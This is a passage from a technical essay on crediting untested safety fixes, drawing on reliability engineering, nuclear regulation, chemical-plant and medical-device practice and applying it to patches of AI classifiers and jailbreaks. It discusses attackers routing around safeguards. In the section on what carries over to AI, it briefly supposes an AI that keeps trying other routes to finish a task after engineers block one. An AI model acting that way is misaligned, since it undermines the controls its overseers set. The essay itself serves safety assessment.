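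Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed the idea in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (2011), after the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Experts there could not agree that the protection software would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. At one stage they seemed to reason that, because they were fairly confident of that figure, they could safely claim 1 in 1,000 and treat it as true.

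Bishop and colleagues worked out when such a step is justified. Suppose an assessor has a doubt x that the failure probability is below y. In the worst case the system fails with probability exactly y if the assessor is right, and fails every time if the assessor is wrong. The overall chance of failure is then

x + y − xy

This can never be smaller than the doubt x. An assessor who believes a figure of 1 in 10,000 has to be 99.91% sure of it to claim 1 in 1,000. The same arithmetic limits the credit a fix can earn, except that a failed fix returns the system to its old risk instead of making failure certain.

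A little testing greatly lowers the failure probability an assessor can claim, because a system that fails every time cannot pass even one test. Before testing, an assessor who is 99% sure that the failure probability is below 0.0005 can claim no lower than about 0.0105. After the system handles 50 demands without failing, the assessor can claim 0.00057.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, applied the method to a new system that is "thought to be better" than the one it replaces. They include software with its bugs fixed among their examples. If the old system's failure probability is known to be q, and the assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse, the new system's expected failure probability could be as high as

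1 − c(1 − q)

With q = 0.001 and c = 0.9, the worst case is about 0.10, a hundred times worse than the old system. With c = 1, it is 0.001, the same as the old system. So even certainty that a change did no harm does not justify claiming any risk reduction before testing.

The result is much harsher than the credit formula because it rests on fewer assumptions. The credit formula relies on an estimate of e, while "no worse" allows the improvement to be zero. The formula also assumes that a failed fix changes nothing, but Littlewood and colleagues put no limit on the damage if the new system is worse. A developer who uses the credit formula has to defend both the estimate and the assumption that a failed fix does no harm.

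The second is easier to defend for some fixes than for others. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, give the example of adding an independent monitor that can trigger a safe shutdown. The system with the monitor should fail only where the old one would have failed, though they note that added safety equipment occasionally makes things worse. Putting a new filter in front of an unchanged AI model is a change of this kind, but retraining the model isn't, because it can alter behaviour that had nothing to do with the incident.

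Testing also helps here, up to a point. If the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure probability was at most 0.001, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, ten successful demands reduce the worst-case failure probability from 0.11 to 0.005. A thousand reduce it to 0.00104. Further successes can't take it below 0.001, because the assessor's stated beliefs allow for a new system with exactly that failure probability. The assessor could get below this limit by giving some probability that the old system had no faults, but not after an incident, because the old system has just failed. The assessor would then need to describe the old system's likely failure rates in more detail.

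Littlewood and colleagues also warn against a shortcut that looks cautious. An assessor who is certain the new system is no worse than the old one might start from the old system's full range of likely failure rates and update it with the new system's test results. In one of their examples, 100,000 successful demands leave a worst case of about 0.000026, while the shortcut gives about 0.000009. The shortcut assumes that a bad new system would be bad in the way the old one might have been, and so would soon fail in testing. But a fix could turn a terrible system into a mediocre one that passes more tests and is still not good enough.

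Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when test results may be correlated, a perfect record can sometimes give less confidence than a record with a few failures, presumably because a long run of passes may mean that the tests all checked much the same thing.

### The objection that p is a guess

An obvious objection to the credit formula is that nobody knows p. Littlewood and colleagues, who have studied such arguments for years, knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on their confidence that a new system was no worse. A developer that needs a tenfold reduction may well claim 91% confidence because it needs that figure.

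A safety case that leaves out p, the probability that the fix works, still assumes a value for it. Giving full credit assumes that p is 1, which is harder to defend than 0.7. Giving no credit assumes that p is 0, which is usually too low but errs on the safer side.

A rough estimate of p is still useful. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) made a similar point about calculations of very unlikely disasters. If a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Both inputs are rough, but changing either of them severalfold would still leave the published figure far too low. Similarly, an assessor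 who knows only that p is between 0.5 and 0.8 can reject a claimed risk reduction factor of 100, because the factor is between 2 and 5.

Past experience can narrow the range. Salako and colleagues note that bug fixes occasionally make a system less reliable, and that how often this has happened in similar circumstances limits an assessor's confidence that a repaired system is no worse. A record of how often similar fixes worked would limit p in the same way. It is hard to decide which fixes count as similar, particularly for AI models, where developers have published few such records.

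Breaking p into parts also helps. For a fix to work, the developer must have found the real cause, designed a suitable remedy, installed it everywhere, and so on. If seven such conditions are independent and each is 95% likely to hold, the chance that all hold is only 70%. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) looked at a small part of an AI safety case and found that to be 95% confident in a claim that depended on seven components, they needed 99.3% confidence in each. They found such numbers hard to produce, but thought the attempt improved the safety case.

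The safest way to use the formula is to calculate what p would have to be for the system to meet its limit, rather than choosing p first, and then ask whether anyone is willing to defend that figure. Littlewood and colleagues recommend using their own model this way, to expose the assumptions behind a more optimistic one. A convenient guess is much harder to hide when the safety case has to state that its conclusion depends on being 91% sure an untested fix works.

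### Why several fixes do not simply multiply

After a serious incident, developers usually make more than one fix. They may retrain the model, add a filter and tighten monitoring, then multiply the three risk reduction factors together. Two fixes with a factor of 3.3 each would give a combined factor of more than 10, and three would give about 36. Multiplying is correct only if the fixes succeed or fail independently, and if each removes the same fraction of the remaining risk regardless of what the others have removed.

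Fixes made after the same incident often share a cause of failure. If the engineers have misunderstood what went wrong, every fix based on their diagnosis may fail. Two safeguards trained on the same examples may miss the same cases. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a shared mistake that defeats every fix. If there is no such mistake, each fix has an independent 87.5% chance of working, so its overall chance of working is still 70%.

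| Number of fixes | Factor if independent | Factor with a 20% chance of a shared mistake | Factor if all work or all fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 35 | 4.95 | 3.3 |

Adding more fixes cannot raise the factor above 5 if they all rely on the same diagnosis, which may be wrong. A second opinion on the diagnosis would help more than a third fix. Ord and colleagues likewise note that a second argument reduces the doubt left by the first if the two are independent.

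Fixes can also overlap when they all work. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. If the misses are unrelated, only 1% of requests get past both. If both filters miss the same well-disguised 10%, the second filter adds nothing. Engineers have long faced this problem with redundant software, where separately designed programs do the same job in case one fails. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, call it unrealistic to assume that such programs fail independently.

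The arithmetic is different when the fixes address separate flaws. If two flaws each account for half the risk, the reductions add up:

residual risk = R(1 − s₁p₁e₁ − s₂p₂e₂)

With p = 0.7 and e = 0.99 for both fixes, the overall factor is again 3.3. A mistake shared by both fixes does not change this average, but it makes both flaws more likely to remain open at once. A safety case therefore has to show which fixes act on the same part of the risk before it combines their credit.

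## Fix effectiveness factors in weapons and rocket testing

For decades, military engineers have made numerical estimates of how well unproven fixes will work. A new vehicle or missile goes through months of testing, faults appear, and engineers redesign whatever failed. Programme managers then want to know how reliable the system is, but all their data come from the version before the redesign. Testing the new version as thoroughly could take months more, and each missile test uses up a missile.

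This field is called reliability growth. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes the traditional cycle as testing the system, tracing each failure to its cause, changing the design, and testing again to check that the fault is gone and the change has not created a new one. Analysts distinguish "demonstrated" reliability, which rests only on test results, from "projected" reliability, which adds credit for fixes not yet tested.

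### The AMSAA–Crow projection

One well-known projection takes its name from AMSAA, the US Army's Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, and from the analyst L. H. Crow. The formula, as given in the US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), is

projected failure rate = λ₀ + Σ(1 − dᵢ)λᵢ + d̄·h

Here λ₀ is the failure rate from faults that engineers chose not to fix, often because a fix would cost too much. Each fault they do fix has a failure rate λᵢ and a fix effectiveness factor dᵢ, the fraction of that rate the fix is assumed to remove. The average of these factors is d̄, and h is the rate at which new faults are appearing when the test ends.

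Suppose a system runs for 1,000 hours and ten faults each cause one failure, a failure rate of 0.010 an hour. Engineers fix all ten faults, each fix has an effectiveness factor of 0.7, and new faults are still appearing at 0.004 an hour. The known faults now contribute 0.3 × 0.010 = 0.003, and the last term adds 0.7 × 0.004 = 0.0028. The projected failure rate is 0.0058 an hour, a risk reduction factor of 1.7.

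The last term corrects an overstatement in the middle term, which is why it includes faults that haven't appeared yet, let alone been fixed. Ten failures in 1,000 hours gives an estimated rate of 0.010 per hour for the whole system, including faults that testers have not seen. About 0.004 of that comes from unseen faults, so the ten known ones account for only 0.006. The fixes remove 70% of 0.006, or 0.0042, leaving 0.0058 of the original 0.010. This is the same as setting s to 0.6 and p·e to 0.7 in the credit formula above.

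If new faults were still appearing at 0.010 an hour, the same as the overall failure rate, the projected failure rate would also be 0.010 and the ten fixes would earn no credit. A system that produces a different fault every time it fails probably has many faults, so removing ten makes little difference.

The Department of Defense gives a fuller example, using simulated data from a 400-hour test with 42 failures. Ten came from faults that nobody would fix. The other 32 came from 16 faults, whose fixes had effectiveness factors between 0.46 and 0.92. An older method, which only scaled down the count of past failures, projected that the failure rate would fall from 0.105 an hour to 0.045. AMSAA–Crow also accounts for faults that the test did not reveal, and it projected a fall to 0.066. This lowers the risk reduction factor from 2.4 to 1.6.

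Missiles need a slightly different calculation because analysts count firings instead of hours. *Discrete Reliability Projection* (Snyder, Fregeau and Spalding, 2014) analyzes data from an air-to-ground missile that succeeded in 16 of 27 firings, or 59%. Engineers traced the 11 failures to seven faults and gave the fixes factors of 0.70 to 0.95, which raised the projected success rate to 82%. Even perfect fixes would have raised it only to about 85%, because most of the remaining projected failures come from faults that had never appeared. With the original factors and the assumption that the missile had no other faults, the projection would have been 93%.

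### Where the factors come from

The most quoted figures come from AMSAA's own history. The Department of Defense cites a 1990 study by Ellner and Trapnell, which found an average factor of 0.70 across a collection of military systems, with a median of 0.71 and a range of 0.55 to 0.85. Software fixes may do better, according to a footnote that gives no number. The 0.70 has since become a standard assumption. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference*, the documentation for a commercial reliability program, suggests it as a planning value for anyone without their own records.

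The range of 0.55 to 0.85 covers averages for whole systems, so individual fixes must vary more widely. An average of 0.70 could mean that every fix removes 70% of its fault's failures, or that seven fixes in ten work perfectly and the rest do nothing. The expected failure rate is the same in both cases, but the difference matters to an engineer relying on one particular fix. ReliaSoft leans towards partial success, warning that a corrective action rarely eliminates a fault completely.

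Even when fixes are highly effective on average, they can reduce the failure rate only so far. Engineers always leave some faults unfixed, and the Department of Defense advises most programmes to plan on fixing faults that account for no more than 96% of the initial failure rate. The last column of this table assumes that engineers fix the faults behind 95% of that rate, and that testers eventually find all of those faults.

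| Average factor | Risk reduction in the 1,000-hour example | Most that any amount of testing and fixing could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.70 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.85 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 1.00 | 2.5 | 20 |

In past programmes, systems entered testing with, on average, 30% of the reliability they had when mature, so a whole development programme of finding and fixing faults improved them by a factor of a little over three. A company that claims a factor of 10 for one patch is claiming a much larger improvement than these whole programmes achieved on average.

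The National Research Council says the factor for a particular fix comes from subject-matter experts or historical data, and Snyder and colleagues note that it usually rests on engineering judgement. The main outside check applies to the whole programme. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation requires each programme to include a planned reliability growth curve in its test plan and expects updates as results come in. When a planner builds the curve from an assumed average factor, a large gap between the curve and later results can show that the assumption was too generous, but not which fix fell short.

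The Department of Defense warns that reliability projections become less accurate when someone moves a fault from the "will not fix" list to the "will fix" list. Moving a fault takes no work, yet it raises the projected reliability immediately. The department is also wary of temporary fixes, because a stopgap fitted during testing may seem to work, but the production version can be different and needs its own test.

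### How projections compare with later tests

The evidence for these methods is weaker than their long use suggests. The National Research Council's panel accepted growth models for planning tests and tracking progress, but it did not support using them to forecast reliability without a comprehensive validation. It expected such a validation to show regularly that the models cannot predict beyond "the very near future".

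Projecting one step ahead, from the tested version to the version with its latest fixes, is less ambitious. The panel was concerned that this projection is most attractive to a programme that has just missed its reliability target, because credit for recent fixes might close the gap. If the gap is large, the panel argued, subjective factors cannot credibly show that the system complies, and further testing may be needed. An AI developer whose safeguards have just failed is in much the same position.

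Military systems also face an operational test at the end of development, under more realistic conditions. The Department of Defense reports that an "unacceptably high percentage" of systems had missed their reliability thresholds at this stage. These failures show that a system often falls short of its target even after a long programme of fixing faults. They are not direct evidence that the factors were wrong, because the department mainly blames programmes that entered testing with too many faults. Planners allow for some shortfall by aiming above the requirement. In one of the department's examples, a system has to run for 65 hours between failures, and its developers aim for 90. They expect the figure to drop by 10% when soldiers use the system, and they need a further margin to pass a short test with reasonable confidence.

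Snyder and colleagues also show how credit for a fix can be counted as if it were test data. In their second example, engineers fixed a missile fault after 11 firings, 8 of them successful, and then fired 13 more. Assuming that the fix was perfect, the analysts estimated that the first 11 firings would have produced 9.06 successes with the fix in place. They added this to the 10 real successes from the later firings and calculated an 80% confidence interval of 65% to 90% for the missile's reliability. The interval is narrower than either set of firings could support alone, but it does not account for uncertainty about whether the fix was perfect.

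### Failure discounting

Rocket engineers have even fewer trials to work with. Lloyd (1986), in *Forecasting reliability growth*, described a way to estimate reliability when the requirement is very high and test data are limited. A related practice, failure discounting, starts from the idea that an old failure should count for less once engineers have fixed its cause. The simplest version asks a panel of specialists how much less, which is a fix effectiveness factor under another name. ReliaWiki's *Failure Discounting* gives a rule that relies on later successes instead:

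f = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/S)

Here f is the weight of the old failure, C is a chosen confidence level, and S is the number of successes since the fix, not counting the first. At 90% confidence, the failure still has a weight of 1 after one success. The weight falls to 0.90 after two, 0.68 after three and 0.21 after eleven. If the same fault recurs, the weight goes back to 1.

Under this rule, a fix earns no credit until the system has flown with it. The AMSAA average would reduce a failure's weight to 0.3 as soon as engineers install the fix, whereas failure discounting takes eight successful launches to reduce it that far.

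The rule can still overestimate a rocket's reliability. In ReliaWiki's example, 7 of 22 launches fail, a success rate of 68%. The rule discounts the seven failures to about 1.5, which raises the estimated reliability to 93%. Some increase is reasonable, because the early failures happened before the fixes. But the 16 launches after the last repeat of a known fault include two failures, a success rate of 88%. Both failures came from new faults, and the rule has no term for faults that have yet to appear.

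It is also lenient when a fix fails. Five of the first six launches fail, and two of those failures repeat faults that engineers had supposedly fixed. Each repeat restores its fault's weight to 1, but the worked table counts the original failure and its repeat as a single failure. After one success in six launches, the estimated reliability is 59%.

The formula is less cautious than it sounds. f is an upper confidence limit on the chance that the fault will recur in any one launch, but the method counts f as a fraction of a past failure and divides it by the number of launches. By launch 22, the first fault has a weight of 0.109, so it adds only 0.5 percentage points to the estimated chance of failure, even though the evidence is compatible with an 11% chance of recurrence per launch.

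Simulations also suggest that discounting failures can overstate reliability. According to the National Research Council, studies of two discounting methods that Lloyd introduced in 1987 found them "strongly positively biased", especially when the system was improving only slowly. In *The Effect of Discounting Failures and Weighting Data* (1990), Woods simulated systems with five causes of failure over ten phases of testing, repeating each case 500 times. Estimates that pooled all the test data were too high when Woods discounted failures after every success or every third success. Waiting for at least five successes between discounts substantially reduced this bias.

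### What carries over to AI

The allowance for unseen faults also works well for AI. A developer can record how often testers find a new kind of jailbreak rather than a variant of a known one. If testers keep finding new kinds at a steady rate, patching the known ones should earn little credit, however well each patch works. The developer has to be strict about what counts as new, because if it files a slightly altered jailbreak as a new fault, the old patch keeps credit it should have lost.

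The main difference is that attackers, unlike hardware faults, adapt to fixes. AMSAA–Crow assumes that faults occur independently and that fixing one leaves the others unchanged, so it doesn't account for attackers switching to another route. Suppose the ten faults in the 1,000-hour example were jailbreaks, and half the misuse that the patches blocked moved to other routes. The rate would then fall only to 0.0079, and the risk reduction factor would drop from 1.7 to 1.3. Accidental failures are closer to the hardware case, unless the AI keeps trying other ways to finish a task after engineers block one.

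Test conditions also matter more for AI. Reliability estimates apply only to the conditions of the tests behind them. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test and fix in the cold, which then does worse in the heat despite having fewer faults. Military planners can at least specify the mix of terrain and temperatures they expect, but attackers choose the conditions an AI model faces.

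We have little reason to think that 0.70 is the right factor for an AI patch. It comes from military systems, whose engineers can often examine the broken part and may have far longer to work on a fix. In one of the Department of Defense's planning examples, engineers can address a fault during a scheduled repair period only if it appears at least four months beforehand. An AI developer may update a classifier within a day. AMSAA–Crow also assumes that fixes create no new faults, which is hard to guarantee after retraining a model. The footnote about software does not help much either, because a programmer can often identify the faulty line of code, but nobody can do that for a model's behaviour.

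Failure discounting would be easy to misuse for AI. Every rocket launch stresses the repaired part, so every success is some evidence that the repair works. But most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with the jailbreak its developer has just patched. If the developer counted each harmless conversation as a success, the old failure would shrink to a hundredth of its weight after 230 conversations, which a popular service might handle in seconds. The developer should count only attempts that could have defeated the patch.

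## Rules for crediting safety measures in nuclear plants, chemical plants and medical devices

Weapons engineers can give a new fix fractional credit, such as 0.70. Regulators of nuclear reactors, chemical plants and medical devices rely more on conditions for earning credit. A measure that meets all the conditions earns credit, often up to a fixed limit, and one that misses any of them usually earns none. Owners of good equipment in all three industries complain about this, sometimes with good reason.

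### How the US nuclear regulator credits a crew's repairs

When inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) find that a plant has broken a rule, the agency estimates how much risk the lapse added and assigns it a colour. This is called the "significance determination process". Green means the lapse raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 1 in a million per year. White covers increases from there to 1 in 100,000, yellow covers those up to 1 in 10,000, and red covers anything larger. A result above green can bring extra inspections, so companies often contest the estimate.

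Much of the argument concerns recovery, meaning whether the crew could have repaired a broken pump, or used something else, before the core overheated. The NRC's worksheets credit such an action only if five conditions are met. The crew must have enough time, and conditions in the plant must let them reach the equipment. Written procedures must exist, and staff must have trained on them in conditions similar to the assumed accident. Any equipment they need must be available and ready for use.

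If any of these five conditions fails, the default is no credit. If all five hold, the simplified worksheets assign an attempt to recover failed equipment about a 1 in 10 chance of failing, which is a risk reduction factor of 10. The conditions are mostly about preparation, and none requires anyone to have done the job successfully. An action can therefore earn a factor of 10 without a test that could have shown it failing.

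For more serious findings, NRC analysts replace the simple figure with a detailed estimate. They did this for the Clinton plant in Illinois after staff returned an emergency diesel generator to service in May 2018 without reopening the valves that supply its starting air. For six and a half days the generator could not have started, and for three and a half of those days a second emergency generator was out for maintenance. The NRC (2018) estimated that the lapse had added 3.8 in a million per year to the frequency of core damage, which made it a preliminary white finding. Exelon, the plant's owner, replied in *Clinton Power Station Regulatory Conference* (2018) that the true figure was about 1 in 100 million, almost 400 times lower.

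Both sides used similar methods. They disagreed about how often the crew would fail at three ways of restoring power.

| Action | NRC's chance of failure | Exelon's chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Find the closed valves and start the generator | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| Connect portable equipment | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| Borrow power from a third generator | 0.27 | 0.096 |

The NRC allowed the crew one hour to start the original generator. After that, procedures would lead them to shed electrical loads and connect the portable equipment, and starting the generator would mean undoing that work. Nobody had written a procedure or trained for this, so the analysts gave no credit for starting the generator after the first hour, although core damage would have been about twelve more hours away. They gave some credit for the portable equipment, but reduced it because the task was complex, staff had little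 training in it, and nobody had ever set up that arrangement.

Exelon complained that the NRC undervalued its operators' knowledge, the time they had and the procedures they would follow. In a timed trial that Exelon offered as evidence, one of its operators found the closed valves in 11 minutes from knowledge of the system alone. Following the procedure took 29 minutes, including opening the valves. Six operators from other plants all found the valves within 32 minutes. These replay tests of one known fault are good evidence that a trained person can find closed valves quickly. But the NRC's estimates had allowed for the stress of a real blackout, which a timed walk around a plant can't easily reproduce.

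The NRC had already given generous credit for repairing the generator. Past data suggested an 88% chance of failing to recover such a generator, but the analysts used 20% because this fault was easier to repair than most. With the 88% figure, the finding would have been yellow. With Exelon's 0.5%, it would have been green, at 0.1 in a million. But the same model gave 0.54 in a million when the valves were open and the generator had only its ordinary chance of failing. Exelon's figure made the plant look safer with a disabled generator than with a working one, because it put the chance of a failed repair below the chance that a healthy generator fails. An AI safety case can include the same check. If the credit for a fix makes the system look safer than it would have been without the flaw, the credit is probably too high.

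A company can present its evidence at a regulatory conference, but NRC staff decide whether to depart from the default. That differs from the AI frameworks described earlier, where the company making the fix also decides how much risk reduction to credit it with.

### Credit for the portable equipment bought after Fukushima

In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of electrical power and of their normal source of cooling water. Plants bought portable generators, pumps and compressors under a strategy the industry called FLEX. Since the equipment was on site, owners wanted their risk models to count it in less extreme accidents too. A lower estimated risk could support requests for more flexible operating rules.

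The industry first proposed taking credit before there was much evidence. Its papers suggested a default of 0.1 for the chance that a crew would fail to deploy the equipment. NRC staff objected in *NRR\DRA PRA Licensing Branch Comments on Industry White Papers for Crediting FLEX* (2015) that no analyses or data supported that value. In 2016, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, published NEI 16-06, a guidance document that offered plants three levels of effort: a qualitative argument, a simplified calculation, or full inclusion in the plant's risk model. In comments on how to credit FLEX, NRC staff asked the industry to make clear that qualitative insights could not replace quantitative inputs.

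In its formal assessment of NEI 16-06, in May 2017, the NRC let plants include FLEX in their models but did not accept the industry's figures as they stood. Plants had to account for the uncertainty in FLEX failure rates. Existing methods for estimating human error also did not cover jobs such as clearing debris, towing a generator into place or laying hoses, so plants had to submit their estimates for these jobs to the NRC for review until better methods existed. An owner could therefore claim some credit, but only by submitting its assumptions for independent review.

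The industry's failure data for portable equipment were also "extremely limited", according to *Modeling of Portable Mitigation Equipment in PRA* (Presley, 2017). Plant owners began collecting more that year. Montecalvo (2020), in *NRC’s audit results for the PWROG’s FLEX OpE data collection and analysis*, told an industry meeting that the NRC had already given credit for FLEX, although failure data remained one of two unsolved problems.

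The draft results showed higher failure rates than an analyst would have estimated from ordinary plant equipment. Portable diesel generators failed to start about three times as often as permanently installed ones, and failed while running about five times as often. For one type of electric pump, the running failure rate was 80 times higher.

Even these figures may have been too favourable. NRC's *Regulatory Audit Summary* (2020) found that the draft had no explicit definition of a failure. Some generators that needed battery charging cables to start were counted as successes, although nobody had confirmed that the cables would be available in an emergency. Auditors also asked whether every recorded test had included starting the generator, and whether the generators had run under load. A generator that runs well without a load may still overheat when it has to supply power. The same questions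 apply to any count of successful tests of an AI safeguard.

The final figures appeared two years later in Degonish (2022), *FLEX Equipment Data Collection and Analysis*, which gathered records from 99 plants. The plants' 180 portable diesel generators failed to start 67 times in 1,549 attempts, which gives a failure probability of 4.35% per start. They broke down 9 times in 937 hours of running, an estimated rate of about 1% per hour. The average test lasted only about 36 minutes, so estimating how the generators would perform over a full day means extrapolating a long way.

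At these rates, a single generator has about a 25% chance of failing to start or breaking down within 24 hours, so it earns a risk reduction factor of 4 at most. An analyst who assumed that portable generators were as reliable as installed ones would put the chance of failure near 6% and the factor near 16. A spare helps unless the same fault disables both generators, but the draft study had not analysed shared faults.

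In the Clinton dispute, the NRC's and Exelon's estimates of the chance that the crew would make a mistake in connecting the portable equipment differed by a factor of 125. When the hardware figures are included, the overall chance of failure if a single portable generator then had to run for a day is about 44% with the NRC's estimate and 25% with Exelon's. Nobody had those figures when the two sides met in 2018. People who argue in detail about one condition for success in a safety case can easily overlook another that is less likely to be met.

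Degonish thought the data might exaggerate long-term failure rates, because they could include early defects that owners would soon fix. He also left out quick repairs that plants could have made. So the owners' complaint has some basis, and the credit may rise again if later experience is better.

The NRC kept crediting FLEX after the data arrived. In November 2025, two transformers were unavailable at the same time for 40 hours. The NRC analyst who evaluated the event credited FLEX but gave no additional credit for recovery, because the transformers' condition made it impossible to repower the safety equipment from outside the plant. For a large study of a reference plant as it stood in 2012, NRC researchers calculated the main results without FLEX and added a separate analysis that included it. AI developers could do the same with little extra work by reporting the residual risk twice,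 once with the untested fix and once without it.

### Layers of protection in chemical plants

Chemical engineers use a simpler method, called layers of protection analysis. They start with something that could go wrong, estimate how often it happens, and multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails:

accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × ...

Probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a safeguard fails when needed. Suppose the controller that stops a tank from overfilling fails once in ten years. An operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and a separate automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

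The method has spread widely. Process Improvement Institute's *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026) estimates that engineers have carried out several million of these analyses. Because the arithmetic is so easy, the method depends on strict rules about which safeguards may enter it. Teaching slides from Purdue University list four requirements for an "independent protection layer":

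- Engineers designed it specifically to prevent the hazard in question.
- It does not depend on whatever started the accident, or on another layer.
- It reduces the risk by at least a factor of ten.
- Someone can audit it.

A safeguard that does not meet one of these criteria gets a PFD of 1, so it drops out of the calculation. If the overflow alarm uses the same level sensor as the controller, a faulty sensor could disable both. The alarm then gets no credit, and the estimate rises to one overflow in 1,000 years. The rule undervalues such an alarm, which would still help if the controller failed for some other reason. An engineer can recover the credit by giving the alarm its own sensor.

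By the same rule, a second classifier trained on the same data as one that a jailbreak has defeated would earn nothing.

The auditability requirement is the most relevant to untested fixes. According to Primatech, a consultancy, a layer is auditable if its design allows periodic checks that it is effective, it achieves its stated PFD, and systems for testing and maintaining it are in place and working. The credit therefore depends on continued testing as well as the initial design. *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* notes that engineers frequently don't address auditability until someone has to carry out the audit, "assuming that even occurs". A Process Improvement Institute paper by the method's originators says that many abuses of the method have become ingrained across the industry.

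### Limits on credit for control systems and people

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, limits the credit given to ordinary control systems, which keep a plant running from minute to minute and often prevent accidents as well. As the consultancy Kenexis explains, engineers may claim a risk reduction factor of no more than 10 for such a system, however well it has performed. The standard also allows the same control system to count at most twice in one accident scenario, and if its failure started the accident, that counts as one of the two. Kenexis warns that a backup controller on "hot standby", ready to take over if the first one stops, does not count as independent.

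The limit of 10 applies even to a modern control system that has run for years without trouble. Staff adjust these systems often, and an uneventful record may only mean that the system has rarely faced the emergency in question. A company can claim more than 10 by designing and managing the control system to the standard's requirements for dedicated safety equipment. Engineers on site may find the limit insultingly low, but their trust in the product does not entitle them to waive it.

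Analysts usually credit an operator who responds to an alarm with reducing risk by a factor of 10, provided that the operator has a clear signal and enough time. Purdue University tells students not to credit the operator more than once in a scenario, and not to count training or preventive maintenance as layers of protection. Both reduce accidents, but the failure probabilities for people and equipment already assume competent staff and regular maintenance, so a separate credit would count the same benefit twice. Similarly, an AI developer that retrains its incident responders after a failure should count the effect once, in how quickly or reliably they respond.

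Safety measures in new plants do get some credit before they are tested. Designers take failure probabilities from published tables, so their early calculations include protection layers that nobody has yet installed or tested on that site. IEC 61511 then requires the company to validate the safety system before the hazard is present. Until then, the credit affects design decisions, but no worker's safety depends on it.

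A fix to a running plant has no such grace period. The standard requires a company to analyse the effects of a change to a safety system, authorise the change and test the result. While part of the system is out of action, the plant may keep operating only if other measures provide enough risk reduction. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to restrict access to the model until someone had tested the repaired classifier.

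### Why credit runs down between tests

Some failures are obvious, such as a pump stopping while people are using it, but a failure in a device that does nothing until an emergency can stay hidden. Engineers call these hidden failures "dangerous undetected" and look for them with a proof test, in which they make the device perform its safety function and repair it if it can't.

Suppose that such failures occur at a constant rate λ per year, and that each test finds them all. If the tests are T years apart, the average probability that the device has already failed is

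PFD(average) = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT) ≈ λT/2

The approximation holds when λT is small. The results below are for a device with a dangerous undetected failure rate of 0.01 a year.

| Time between tests | Average probability of failure | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.005 | 200 |
| 5 years | 0.025 | 41 |
| 10 years | 0.048 | 21 |
| 20 years, with no test in between | 0.094 | 11 |

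Every row describes the same device. Without testing, it loses about 95% of its credit, because a fault that appears in the second year can go undetected for another eighteen. By the end of the twentieth year, there is an 18% chance that the device no longer works.

The formula also assumes that the device worked on the first day, which is uncertain for a new fix. If there is a 10% chance that the device never worked and nobody tests it for 20 years, the average probability of failure rises to 0.18 and the factor falls to about 5. One thorough test at the start would remove that 10% chance.

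Tests can also miss faults. If a yearly test can reveal only nine in ten of the possible faults, the rest accumulate undetected, and over 20 years the risk reduction factor averages 69 instead of 200. A replay test of an AI safeguard misses a much larger share of the possible faults.

An AI classifier can lose its credit much faster than a valve, because attackers learn and developers change the model that the classifier protects. Suppose that a new, undisclosed way past a classifier appears once a year on average, and that each test finds it and leads to a complete repair. With yearly tests, attackers could get past the classifier 37% of the time on average, for a risk reduction factor of 2.7. Monthly tests would cut that to 4% of the time, for a factor of about 25. Real attacks are less regular, and no test finds them all. But a safety case that credits a safeguard with a factor of 25 ought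 to state when someone will test it next, and what happens to the credit if they don't.

### Corrective action in medical devices

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to verify both that they have implemented a safety measure and that it works. They must then evaluate the residual risk and check whether the measure has created new hazards or made an existing one worse. Medical device rules set no numerical ceiling on the credit a measure can receive.

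ISO 13485, the quality-system standard for medical device manufacturers, requires a company to find the cause of a fault, plan and carry out a corrective action, verify that the action does not harm the device's safety or performance, and review whether it was effective. If the action changes the design, the company must review, verify and approve the change before putting it into effect, and validate it where appropriate. Since February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied most of these requirements through its Quality Management System Regulation, which incorporates ISO 13485. The previous US rule also required manufacturers to verify or validate that a corrective action was effective.

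A manufacturer therefore cannot count an untested design change as a finished repair. It also cannot claim a default partial credit, such as 0.70, before the change is tested.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows what this duty is meant to prevent. In 1985 it gave a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, a massive overdose. According to Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation of the accidents, the manufacturer could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a switch that sensed the position of a turntable, changed the design, and claimed the new version was at least five orders of magnitude safer. Four more patients then received overdoses. Investigators traced later accidents to software errors that the change had not addressed. In the terms of the credit formula, the manufacturer had no evidence that the switch contributed to the risk, but assumed that it accounted for nearly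 all of it.

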